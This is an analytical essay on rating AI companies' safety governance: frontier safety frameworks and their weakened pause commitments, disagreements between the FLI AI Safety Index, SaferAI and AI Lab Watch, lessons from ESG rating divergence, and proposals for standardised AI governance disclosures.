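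In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published scores for five companies on the same governance criteria, and Google DeepMind scored 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk. It later lost marks on that criterion because the names of its councils had disappeared. The councils may well meet as often as before, but outsiders no longer know which body to ask about.

The timing makes xAI's removal of specific capability thresholds from its framework look worse. The thresholds appeared in a draft. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them, and in August it published the final framework without them. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen, or it may have removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them. If xAI had kept a change log, listing what it altered and why, it would at least have had to give an explanation that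 others could test.

If a company doesn't publish a log of changes to its policy, an evaluator has to save every version and compare them line by line. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping a public history of its policy. It also explained its largest revision at length, but the reaction shows that people can still disagree a great deal about a change even when a company is open about it.

### The retreat from promises to pause

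Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and turned some of the stricter safeguards, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic no longer promises to follow on its own.

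According to GovAI, Anthropic gave two main reasons for changing its policy. The first was that the risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

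The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers mainly worry that companies can now excuse themselves by pointing to each other. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* added that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that its panel includes prominent advocates. That is a reason to treat the panel's descriptions with some care, but the change in Anthropic's wording is not in dispute.

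OpenAI's April 2025 clause about competitors allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other companies' releases if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than those companies' safeguards. These are real conditions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. It still says it will halt development of a model at the Critical level if the safeguards are missing, and it did slow work on Astra in August 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for a similar clause in version 3.0 of its framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association to which all four companies belong, has argued more generally that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

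Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested when it dropped its commitment to halt development. A footnote in the old policy already said that Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. SaferAI gave the commitment a score of only 50%. GovAI had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. Even so, Anthropic had let people believe that the commitment was binding, and some of them have since lost trust in its other promises.

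The new policy is also easier to check in places. Anyone can see whether Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on schedule and whether it has reached the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, though Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments. Under the old policy, outsiders could not establish whether its safeguards kept risk below "acceptable levels", because Anthropic decided what was acceptable. An evaluator therefore has to score a promise's clarity separately from its strength. Otherwise a company could raise its score by replacing an ambitious promise with a modest one that is easier to verify.

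### When there is no evidence either way

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and watermarking. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the companies had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators, each based on the original wording, and looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, scored lowest, at 13%.

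A company got a point only if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and scored zero on them. The 53% is best read as the share of indicators that companies had publicly shown they met.

This matters most for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Ten or eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, and the average was either 17% or 23%, because the paper lists Palantir with a zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies have a good reason to say little about how they protect their weights, but Wang and colleagues point out that each indicator had been met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible without helping thieves.

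The study treats inapplicable commitments differently. It usually gave companies that make no audio or image models, and so have nothing to watermark, all four points for watermarking, worth 13 percentage points of their total. This helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, with an average of 92%, compared with 84% among the eight companies that do make such models. Comparisons would be fairer if evaluators left indicators that don't apply to a company out of its total, and recorded missing evidence separately from failure, as the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO did.

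The commitments were also vague. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and disagreed on 117, almost a quarter, even though the only possible answers were yes and no. One commitment was simply to "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers credited any constructive step because the White House had never specified what would be enough.

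Companies' own accounts of their compliance did little to establish whether they had complied. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so Wang and colleagues gave it no point. One more sentence from Salesforce might have made this clear. Anthropic has a web page that lists each commitment beside what the company has done about it, which doesn't prove compliance but gives an evaluator a place to start.

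### How good are the reasons for staying vague?

A framework has to cover capabilities that no model has yet, and the right safeguards may not exist yet either. A company that commits to a particular safeguard could later find that it doesn't work or that a cheaper one works better. Anthropic's experience with its thresholds suggests that rigid rules can also discourage a company from admitting what its models can do. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may suit a framework whose purpose is to help the company learn. They think current frameworks serve that purpose better than they serve outsiders who want to hold companies to account.

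Frontier developers also have the same legal reason to be vague as listed companies, because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are supposed to provide this kind of accountability. They are right, but a fine that only specific promises can trigger still encourages developers to make vague ones, unless the law also sets out what a framework has to specify.

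Technical uncertainty is a convincing excuse for gaps in how a framework measures and limits risk, but a weak one for gaps in governance. Nobody has a good method for stating how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and even the best provisions on measuring and limiting risk add up to only 39%. The best governance provisions reach 75%, and banks and nuclear operators worked out the practices long ago. Naming the committee that reviews a release, for example, doesn't require new science.

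The word "may" should be read differently depending on the commitment. A company that says it "may" use additional safeguards against a model that deceives its developers could be admitting that it doesn't yet know what will work. But when xAI writes that it "may" notify the authorities about a threat, it leaves open only whether it will do so.

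## Why do ratings of the same company disagree?

SaferAI scored Meta's safety framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. Two other ratings of frontier developers, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch (2025), put Google DeepMind well ahead. A journalist who looked up only one of the three could report either that Meta is level with Google DeepMind or that it is far behind. All three raters worked mainly from what the companies publish, so much of the disagreement must come from how the raters used that material.

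### From documents to grades

The AI Safety Index appears about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute chose nine companies, mainly by their models' rank on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include developers from North America, Europe and Asia. It assessed them on 37 indicators in six domains. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that readers could follow a company over time, and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use of their models.

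Staff at the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it in grading sheets that set the companies' practices side by side. A reviewer can compare, for example, what Anthropic, Meta and xAI have each published about who decides on a release. The sheets also contain answers to the 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies completed, and summaries of the laws that apply to the companies. Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary policies, partly because their government expects different things of them, so the sheets include summaries of Chinese law.

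Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies. Six were academics and one was the founder of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. Each reviewer covered the domains closest to their expertise and gave every company one letter grade per domain, not one per indicator. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer could give more weight to how a company has treated whistleblowers than to its written whistleblowing policy. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C, 1 for a D and 0 for an F, with steps in between for plus and minus). It then averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and averaged the six domains to get the overall score.

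| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

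Letter grades can make small differences look important. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+, in the December 2025 edition of its Index and 2.28, a C, the following July, because the cut-off for a C+ is 2.3. (The July edition still calls it a C+ in one place.) Between the two editions, the panel gained a member and the Index gained two indicators, and either change could move a score by 0.03. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is much harder to explain by these changes.

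The governance grade also covers less than its name suggests. Of its four indicators, one covers the company's legal structure and mission and three cover whistleblowing. Evidence about internal audit, board oversight and who can stop a release belongs to the safety frameworks domain. A reader who wants to know how well OpenAI governs AI therefore needs the grades for both domains, a C and a C+.

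The institute campaigns on AI risk, so it isn't neutral, and it describes the Index as a way of "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". When the previous edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that companies pursuing superintelligence had no plan for managing it safely. The institute leaves the grading to a panel of reviewers, who it says have no conflicts of interest, but it chooses the panel, the indicators and the evidence.

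The institute's views are easiest to see in the information-sharing domain. One of the domain's ten indicators is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could publish everything about its models and still disagree with that statement. This indicator probably has a small effect on a company's grade, but outsiders can't calculate it because the reviewers choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

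### Is Meta level with Google DeepMind or far behind?

AI Lab Watch was the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who scored seven developers on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks from AI. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025. The table compares the three ratings, using the AI Lab Watch figures that Stelling and colleagues cite. (A copy from July 2025 has Google DeepMind at 21%.)

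| Rating | What the rater looked at | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Safety frameworks only | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch | Public information on tests, safeguards, research and plans | 5% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index | Public information and a survey, across six domains | 1.32 out of 4.3 | 2.01 out of 4.3 |

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but the match is a coincidence. Each score measures the company against a different ideal, so only the order of the companies and the gaps between them can be compared. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" on AI Lab Watch and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37% would mean. Others found the numbers useful for spotting where companies differed, which seems the best way to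 use them.

Meta comes fourth in all three ratings, but its distance from Google DeepMind varies. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, which is too small a difference to count as a lead. Before rounding, Meta has about 21.25 points and Google DeepMind 20.5. SaferAI used 65 criteria, so lowering a company's score from 50% to 25% on one criterion of average weight lowers its total by about 0.4 points. Two such changes would bring Meta level with Google DeepMind, and Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about where a passage falls on the scale. The disagreement to explain is that the two companies are effectively tied in SaferAI's rating and far apart in the other two.

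### Scope: what the rating covers

Most of the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta on AI Lab Watch comes from things SaferAI didn't try to score. Stein-Perlman gave the most weight, 27%, to risk assessment, meaning whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind scored 29% there and Meta 1%, a difference worth 7.6 points of the total (28 × 0.27). Safety research, which had 14% of the weight and where Google DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%, adds another 3.9 points. Together, the two categories account for about 70% of the 16.4-point gap.

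SaferAI scored only written commitments, and Meta did relatively well on those. It scored 41% for modelling how its systems could lead to harm, the highest of all twelve companies, and it made more detailed commitments than Google DeepMind to monitor models after release. The two ratings are compatible because, in 2025, Google DeepMind had shown more testing and research, while Meta had written slightly firmer promises about some of its future conduct.

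Raters who cover the same subject can still choose different documents. Anthropic wrote a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in response to new laws. Stelling and colleagues left it out because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive, but the Index's reviewers received evidence from both. For OpenAI, the grading sheets on frameworks list only the Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had published a second framework in May, before the deadline for evidence.

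### Measurement: how evidence becomes a score

The Index's safety frameworks domain is close to a natural experiment on measurement, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, but had its own reviewers do the grading. The five companies that have a framework and appear in both ratings rank in the same order, except that the Index puts Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C-), while SaferAI had Meta very slightly ahead.

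The Index's reviewers had later versions of three frameworks, all from April 2026: version 3.2 of Anthropic's, 3.1 of Google DeepMind's and 2 of Meta's. For OpenAI and xAI, they still had the versions from April and August 2025. So any change in Meta's or Google DeepMind's position could come from the new text, the new readers or both.

The Index's reviewers also saw some old text. SaferAI had marked Google DeepMind down because its framework no longer mentioned the councils, but the sheet on decision-making still described them. A reviewer could reasonably have given the company some credit for them.

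Missing evidence causes more disagreement than ambiguous evidence. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework of their own, and all three signed the same Chinese industry commitments. DeepSeek got an F for frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having dedicated safety teams. SaferAI didn't score any of the three.

The panel also disagreed about how to treat a lack of information about whistleblowing. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation either. The absence of reports could mean that employees feel safe, that they are too afraid to speak, or that no journalist has asked. Readers can't tell how much this disagreement affected the grades, because the reviewers' grades are averaged, and a C and an F give the same result as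 two Ds.

### Weights: how the parts add up

Two people who agree on all the evidence can still rank companies differently if they weight the categories differently, as SaferAI's scores for Microsoft and xAI illustrate. Stelling and colleagues give each of their four dimensions a quarter of the total. The last column of the table shows the two companies' scores if risk identification counts for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each.

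| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total, equal weights | Total, identification at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 25 | 18.25 | 16.0 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16.0 | 17.2 |

With equal weights, Microsoft's total is (7 + 13 + 28 + 25) ÷ 4, or 18.25, and xAI's is 16. With the new weights, Microsoft gets 0.4 × 7 + 0.2 × (13 + 28 + 25), or 16.0, and xAI gets 0.4 × 22 + 0.2 × (21 + 5 + 16), or 17.2. xAI ranks above Microsoft once risk identification counts for more than about 35% of the total.

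Both sets of weights are defensible. Someone could argue for the 40% weight because a company can't control a risk it hasn't identified. Someone else could argue that xAI's 5% for risk treatment is more worrying, because describing a danger protects nobody unless the company acts on it. More evidence about Microsoft or xAI wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about what matters.

Meta's narrow lead over Google DeepMind also depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Meta scores higher on three dimensions, but Google DeepMind scores 27% on risk treatment, compared with Meta's 20%. If risk treatment counted for a third of the total and the other dimensions shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead.

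Other comparisons don't depend on the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and six other companies on all four dimensions, so it ranks above all nine whatever the weights. This is worth checking before arguing about a ranking, and it takes only a few minutes when the rater has published the separate scores.

### What 924 companies show

Ratings of ordinary listed companies have had a similar problem for much longer. Investors use ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records, and these often conflict. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, mainly for 2014, and measured how much of the conflict comes from differences in scope, measurement and weights.

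The average correlation between two agencies' ESG ratings was 0.54, where 1 means that the ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Correlations for individual pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. A company in the top tenth according to one agency could be below average according to another. On governance alone, which here covers matters such as boards, executive pay and audit, the average correlation was only 0.30. Credit ratings, by comparison, have a correlation of about 0.99, probably because the agencies all want to predict default and can use mature financial reports.

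To find the causes, the researchers first sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and corruption, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave each category by looking for the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. Finally, they split the difference between each pair of agencies into three:

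- Scope is the part that comes from categories only one of the two agencies covers.
- Measurement is the part that remains in the shared categories when both agencies' scores get identical weights.
- Weights account for whatever is left.

On average, measurement contributed 56% of the divergence, scope 38% and weights 6%. Measurement was also the main cause in data from 2017. The exact split is less certain because it depends on how the indicators are grouped. With 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. If the researchers had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap between the agencies and attributed all the divergence to scope. Under a different statistical method, scope was as important as measurement, but weights remained a minor cause.

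Some of the disagreement was about plain facts. It should be easy to establish from public records whether the same person is both chief executive and chair of the board, yet the correlation between agencies on this was 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that one rated well tended to do badly with the other.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This rater effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that one analyst rates the whole company, so a good overall impression raises its score in every category. Another, which came up in the researchers' discussions with the agency S&P Global, is that some agencies give a good score on an indicator only if the company has answered the matching question in their questionnaire,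 whatever its actual performance.

### How much of this applies to AI ratings?

The percentages don't apply to AI ratings. Only five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) appear in all three AI ratings, which is far too few to repeat the calculation. AI raters also mostly have to interpret prose, whereas ESG agencies can often start from a number, such as water use or staff turnover.

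Weights may explain more of the disagreement between AI ratings than the 6% they explain between ESG ratings. An ESG rating can combine dozens of categories, so changing the weight of one usually has little effect. SaferAI has only four dimensions and AI Lab Watch had seven categories, and a company can be strong in one and nearly absent from another, as xAI is. The effect of weights in the Index can't be measured because each reviewer uses their own.

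The rater effect could plausibly affect the Index too. A reviewer gives one grade for a company's whole performance in a domain, so a general opinion of Meta or Anthropic could easily influence it. SaferAI's procedure offers more protection because one researcher scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent across companies. The researchers could still share an opinion of a company, but SaferAI published the reasons for each score, so an outsider can look for signs of one.

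A company's grades in the Index also depend partly on whether it answers a survey. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers can improve the company's other grades by filling gaps in the public evidence. Google DeepMind and Meta, for instance, got some credit for whistleblowing rules they had described in the survey but not published in full. xAI took part in the survey for the previous edition but not this one, which may explain a little of its fall.

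AI raters borrow from each other more openly than ESG agencies do. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, along with AI Lab Watch's records of companies' safety research. An error in SaferAI's evidence could therefore also affect the Institute's Index. When all three rank Anthropic first, their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would provide.

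### Which disagreements could common data remove?

If every developer answered the same factual questions on the same date, raters would all work from the same information and would have to guess less about what companies haven't disclosed. They could see whether Google DeepMind's councils still exist, whether Meta's internal auditors examine its AI controls, and whether DeepSeek has a whistleblowing channel. This would remove part of the disagreement over measurement, which is the part most worth removing because when two raters disagree about whether a council exists, one of them must be wrong, while a difference of opinion about whether it is powerful enough can be informative.

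The ESG figures are a reason not to expect too much from standardised reporting. If agencies can't agree on whether a company has separated the roles of chief executive and chair, they need a shared definition as well as public facts, and it has to cover cases such as a chair who was chief executive until last year. Grading would also still depend on judgement. Raters could all know that a company reviews its safeguards every six months and still disagree about whether that is often enough.

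Even with common data, ratings could still cover different things. Two of the six ESG ratings, KLD and MSCI, come from the same provider and probably use very similar data. Differences in scope accounted for 81% of the divergence between them, while measurement accounted for only 17%, compared with 56% on average.

Berg and colleagues consider differences in scope and weights legitimate, because the people who use ratings want different things. The same is true of AI ratings. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool has little reason to care about a developer's plans for superintelligence, while someone worried about human extinction may care about little else. Both can use a rating whose author made different choices if the separate scores are public and they can apply their own weights. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch published their separate scores. The Index gives grades by domain, but a hospital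 that wanted to leave out one indicator couldn't work out the new grade.

For ESG, the researchers recommended that regulators harmonise what companies disclose and require rating agencies to map their indicators to a common set of categories, while letting them choose their own methods. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argued against standardising the ratings themselves, because that would lock in an imperfect measure, make it easier for companies to manipulate and discourage anyone from improving it. The argument is at least as strong for AI, because nobody yet knows which practices best predict safety.

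## What would a standard AI governance report contain?

In a standard report, every company would answer the same questions about its AI governance, in the same terms and at about the same time of year. Many companies already report on subjects such as climate and working conditions in roughly this way, and proposals for AI governance reports draw heavily on those reports.

### What a standard can fix

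A standard can specify much more than the questions. The table lists six things it can fix in advance and how each would help an outside evaluator.

| Element | What a standard could require | What becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Every company answers, even if the answer is "none" | Comparing, because gaps become visible |
| Definitions | One meaning for terms such as "AI system" and "oversight" | Comparing and checking |
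| Unit | Each answer names the model, system or company it covers | Checking |
| Place | All the answers appear in one named section of one report | Finding |
| Schedule | Companies report yearly and mark what has changed | Finding, and comparing over time |
| Format | Each answer carries a label that software can read | Finding the same answer for many companies |

A shared definition of oversight in a standard report would remove at least one cause of disagreement about how many companies' boards oversee AI. The surveys by the Partnership on AI and by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO reached different figures. A committee that advises the SEC, the US securities regulator, cited a much lower figure than either, 15% of the S&P 500, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

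The unit matters because one AI product can involve several companies. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that some readers want to know about a model, others about the system built around it, and others about the corporation. (Wallace works for the Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope advises it.) Suppose a retailer screens job applicants with a vendor's software running on an OpenAI model. "We test for bias" could be true of the model and false of the software, and perhaps nobody has tested either on this retailer's applicants. If the standard required the company to name the unit, a reader would at least know what had been tested.

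A machine-readable format would spare evaluators most of the sifting that Jaworski and Sutton had to do when they studied British annual reports. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which writes widely used sustainability standards, released digital labels for its standards in 2025. GRI's *Draft GSSB Work Program 2026-2028* (2026) gives easier access and comparison as the reason. If AI governance reports had such labels, an evaluator could collect 1,000 companies' answers to one question in a few minutes.

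Companies could still give different answers in a standard report. Allison-Hope and colleagues cite a principle from the European sustainability standards that like things should look alike and different things should look different. A bank with hundreds of AI models should give a longer answer than a retailer with three.

### Partnership on AI's draft

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from July, is for companies in any industry, whether they develop AI or only use it. Its four-part structure comes from existing sustainability standards.

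| Part | What it covers | One of its more pointed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | What the board oversees and what managers are responsible for | How do AI outcomes affect executives' performance evaluations? |
| Strategy | How AI affects the business, and how the company's AI affects people and the environment | What percentage of revenue comes from high-risk uses? |
| Management of impacts, risks and opportunities | How the company finds them, ranks them and responds | What triggers the board's attention, or public disclosure? |
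| Metrics and targets | What the company measures and what it aims for | Which metrics inform the board? |

The governance part has eleven items, six of them on the board. Four cover whether directors have the expertise to oversee AI and keep learning, what part the board and executives play in AI strategy, how the board learns about the effects of AI systems, and how it follows progress against targets. The other two cover whether the board receives, considers and signs off risk assessments or audits of individual systems, and whether it has approved a public commitment to responsible AI. Most companies would be starting from very little on expertise, since only 20% of the 50 companies that Allison-Hope and colleagues examined reported any board training or similar effort on responsible AI.

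The five items on management cover corporate values, policies on AI's effects on people, the teams or committees accountable for AI systems, the handling of legal requirements, and executive incentives, including penalties for breaking the company's commitments on responsible AI. The item on incentives is important because a company that cuts a manager's bonus over a breach probably takes its commitments seriously.

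The draft is less useful for finding out who can stop a release. Its closest question is where "the ultimate authority" lies, and almost any company could truthfully answer "with the board". This is partly because Partnership on AI wrote the draft about whole companies. Its analysis of who reads which documents lists system cards as a main source for business customers, regulators and safety researchers, but only a secondary one for investors. Frontier developers may still have reason to use the draft soon. *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, the post in which Partnership on AI launched it, opens with the stock market listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic.

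The draft is meant to help companies apply the standards they already use, chiefly those of GRI, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) and the European Union, none of which has a standard on AI. It creates no new standard or requirements. Under the European rules, for example, a company has to write its own disclosure on any important topic that the standards don't cover, and the draft suggests what to include if that topic is AI. Building on existing standards spares companies another report and gives the suggestions some indirect legal force wherever a law requires one of those standards.

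It also means the draft standardises rather little. It sets out topics and makes the company the unit of reporting, but each company can choose its wording, whether to follow the four-part structure, and whether to publish in a financial, sustainability or AI report. Reports from two banks that both follow the draft could still be hard to compare.

### Who decides what is worth reporting?

Under the draft, a company should include information if it is material, meaning that leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main readers. The American test is based only on shareholders' decisions. According to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026), a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely find it important when deciding whether to invest.

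The contents of a standard AI governance report depend on who reads it. Financial materiality covers what could affect the company's finances, which matters to investors and lenders. Impact materiality covers how the company affects people and the environment, which matters to readers such as governments and civil society groups. The ISSB uses financial materiality, GRI uses impact materiality and the European standards use both.

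Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 3,000 applicants at a retailer that makes £900 million a year, and the retailer expects the lawsuits to cost £1 million. An investor could sensibly ignore that sum. But the wrongful rejections matter to the applicants, so they would belong in a report based on impact. Such an episode can also become material to investors, for example if customers start to boycott the retailer.

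Limiting reports to material information helps their readers. Partnership on AI tells companies to disregard any requirement in a standard that would produce immaterial information, because unnecessary detail can hide what is important. Without some limit like this, a retailer might have to describe its spam filter at length.

The company decides what to leave out, which makes omissions hard to interpret. If its report doesn't mention a committee for AI risk, the committee may not exist, or the company may consider it immaterial or prefer not to discuss it. The draft advises that readers are unlikely to consider long descriptions of internal structures material. That may be right for most investors, but an evaluator who wants to know who approves a hiring tool needs information about those structures.

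Companies also have an interest in which facts count as important. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, looked at more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which American companies use to announce significant events between their regular reports. About two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. Some of that must reflect real good news, and companies often use these filings to publicise new products, but it gives little reason to think they apply the materiality test evenly to good and bad news. The researchers want the SEC to issue guidance on what makes an AI risk material.

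In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted 14 to two, with two abstentions, to recommend disclosure guidelines for AI (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who disagrees that AI needs special treatment, told members the same day that existing rules already cover material information about AI and have lasted because they rely on materiality instead of "ever-expanding checklists" (Atkins, *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2025).

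Atkins has a point that checklists tend to grow with each new technology. But the existing rules produced the filings that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues studied, in which companies averaged 2.7 different sentences on AI risk. Atkins could reply that a typical shareholder may need no more than that. Even then, the rules would be of little use to a hospital choosing a supplier.

A reasonable compromise would be to apply materiality to long explanations but not to a few short facts. Naming the committee that oversees AI takes only one line, so it can't hide more important information. The advisory committee's proposal partly follows this approach. It would have companies disclose any board oversight of AI but report on their use of AI only "if material". However, it also wanted the SEC to consider materiality when fitting all of these disclosures into existing rules, so board oversight isn't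 fully exempt. A standard could also require a company that skips a question to write "not material" and explain why, so that readers could tell whether the company had judged the question immaterial or just left it out.

### One question, three forms

The wording of a question affects how much an evaluator can do with the answer. The table shows three ways to ask about board oversight of AI risk. The first paraphrases an item in the draft, and the other two are illustrations.

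| Form | Question | What an evaluator can compare | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open prompt | How does the board learn about AI risks? | How information reaches the board, if the company describes it | Write a paragraph that would fit any company |
| Yes or no, with evidence | Did the board or a committee review an AI risk assessment in the past financial year? If so, name the body, give the date and link to the document that assigns it this duty. | Which companies do it, and whose duty it is | Put one slide in front of the board and answer "yes" |
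| Number | At how many meetings in the past financial year was AI risk a separate agenda item? | Differences between companies and from year to year | Spread one discussion over four meetings |

Suppose a bank and a retailer both answer an open prompt about how their boards oversee AI. The bank replies that its board "receives regular updates on emerging technologies, including AI". The retailer explains that its head of data reports to the audit committee before the company buys any system that affects staff or customers. An evaluator learns a lot about the retailer and almost nothing about the bank, but can't conclude that the retailer's oversight is better, because the bank's lawyers may just have been more cautious. Open prompts are nevertheless common in standard forms, including the questionnaire for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima process.

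Both companies answer "yes" to the second question. The bank names its risk committee and a meeting on 14 May, and links to terms of reference that mention AI. The retailer names its audit committee and a meeting on 3 September, but the linked terms don't mention AI, so the review may depend on the current chair's interest in the subject. Giving a date also makes a false answer riskier, because a director or a regulator with access to the minutes could show that no review took place. The evaluator still can't see how long either committee spent on the assessment.

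For the third question, the bank reports four meetings and the retailer one. A ranking would put the bank first, but the bank may have far more AI to oversee, or it may have met four times because a system failed. Once companies know a ranking uses the number, they also have a reason to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable when it becomes a target. Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Risk Management*, warn that the law applies to their own scoring system, since a company could look mature on paper and still cause harm.

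Partnership on AI observes that numbers often become useful only when a company adds context. A standard question could combine the three forms:

> In the past financial year, did the board or one of its committees review a risk assessment of the company's AI systems? If so, name the body, give the date of each review and list the systems covered. Describe one decision that changed as a result, or state that none did.

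The final request is hard to answer with boilerplate. A company could still pick a trivial decision, and its lawyers may dislike admitting that nothing changed, but an evaluator can follow up on either answer.

Only three of the draft's eleven governance items are phrased as "whether" questions, so most would need rewriting to work like this. Even the item on signing off risk assessments combines several questions. A company could be tempted to answer "yes" even if its board received a summary but never discussed it or signed anything. A standard would need separate questions on whether the board received, discussed and approved the assessment.

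### Other sources of questions

Dotan and colleagues' maturity model, a tool for judging how developed an organisation's practices are, has about 60 statements in nine topics. The researchers derived them from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The statements describe concrete actions, often for a single system. One example is "We document the residual risks of this AI system", where residual risks are those the company has decided not to reduce.

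This makes the model a good complement to Partnership on AI's draft. None of its statements mentions the board, but they are much more detailed than the draft about what staff do with a particular system, including whether they list it in an inventory, track its errors and can switch it off. The draft would probably be more useful to an investor, and the maturity model to a public buyer.

An evaluator scores each statement from 1 to 5 and must cite evidence. The score depends on how much of the recommended activity the company covers, how robust its process is, and how varied its contributors are. Each of these is rated low (one point), medium (two) or high (three). A company that tests for every listed risk (high), but only when a customer asks (low) and with input only from its engineers (low), gets five points, which the model converts to a score of 2.

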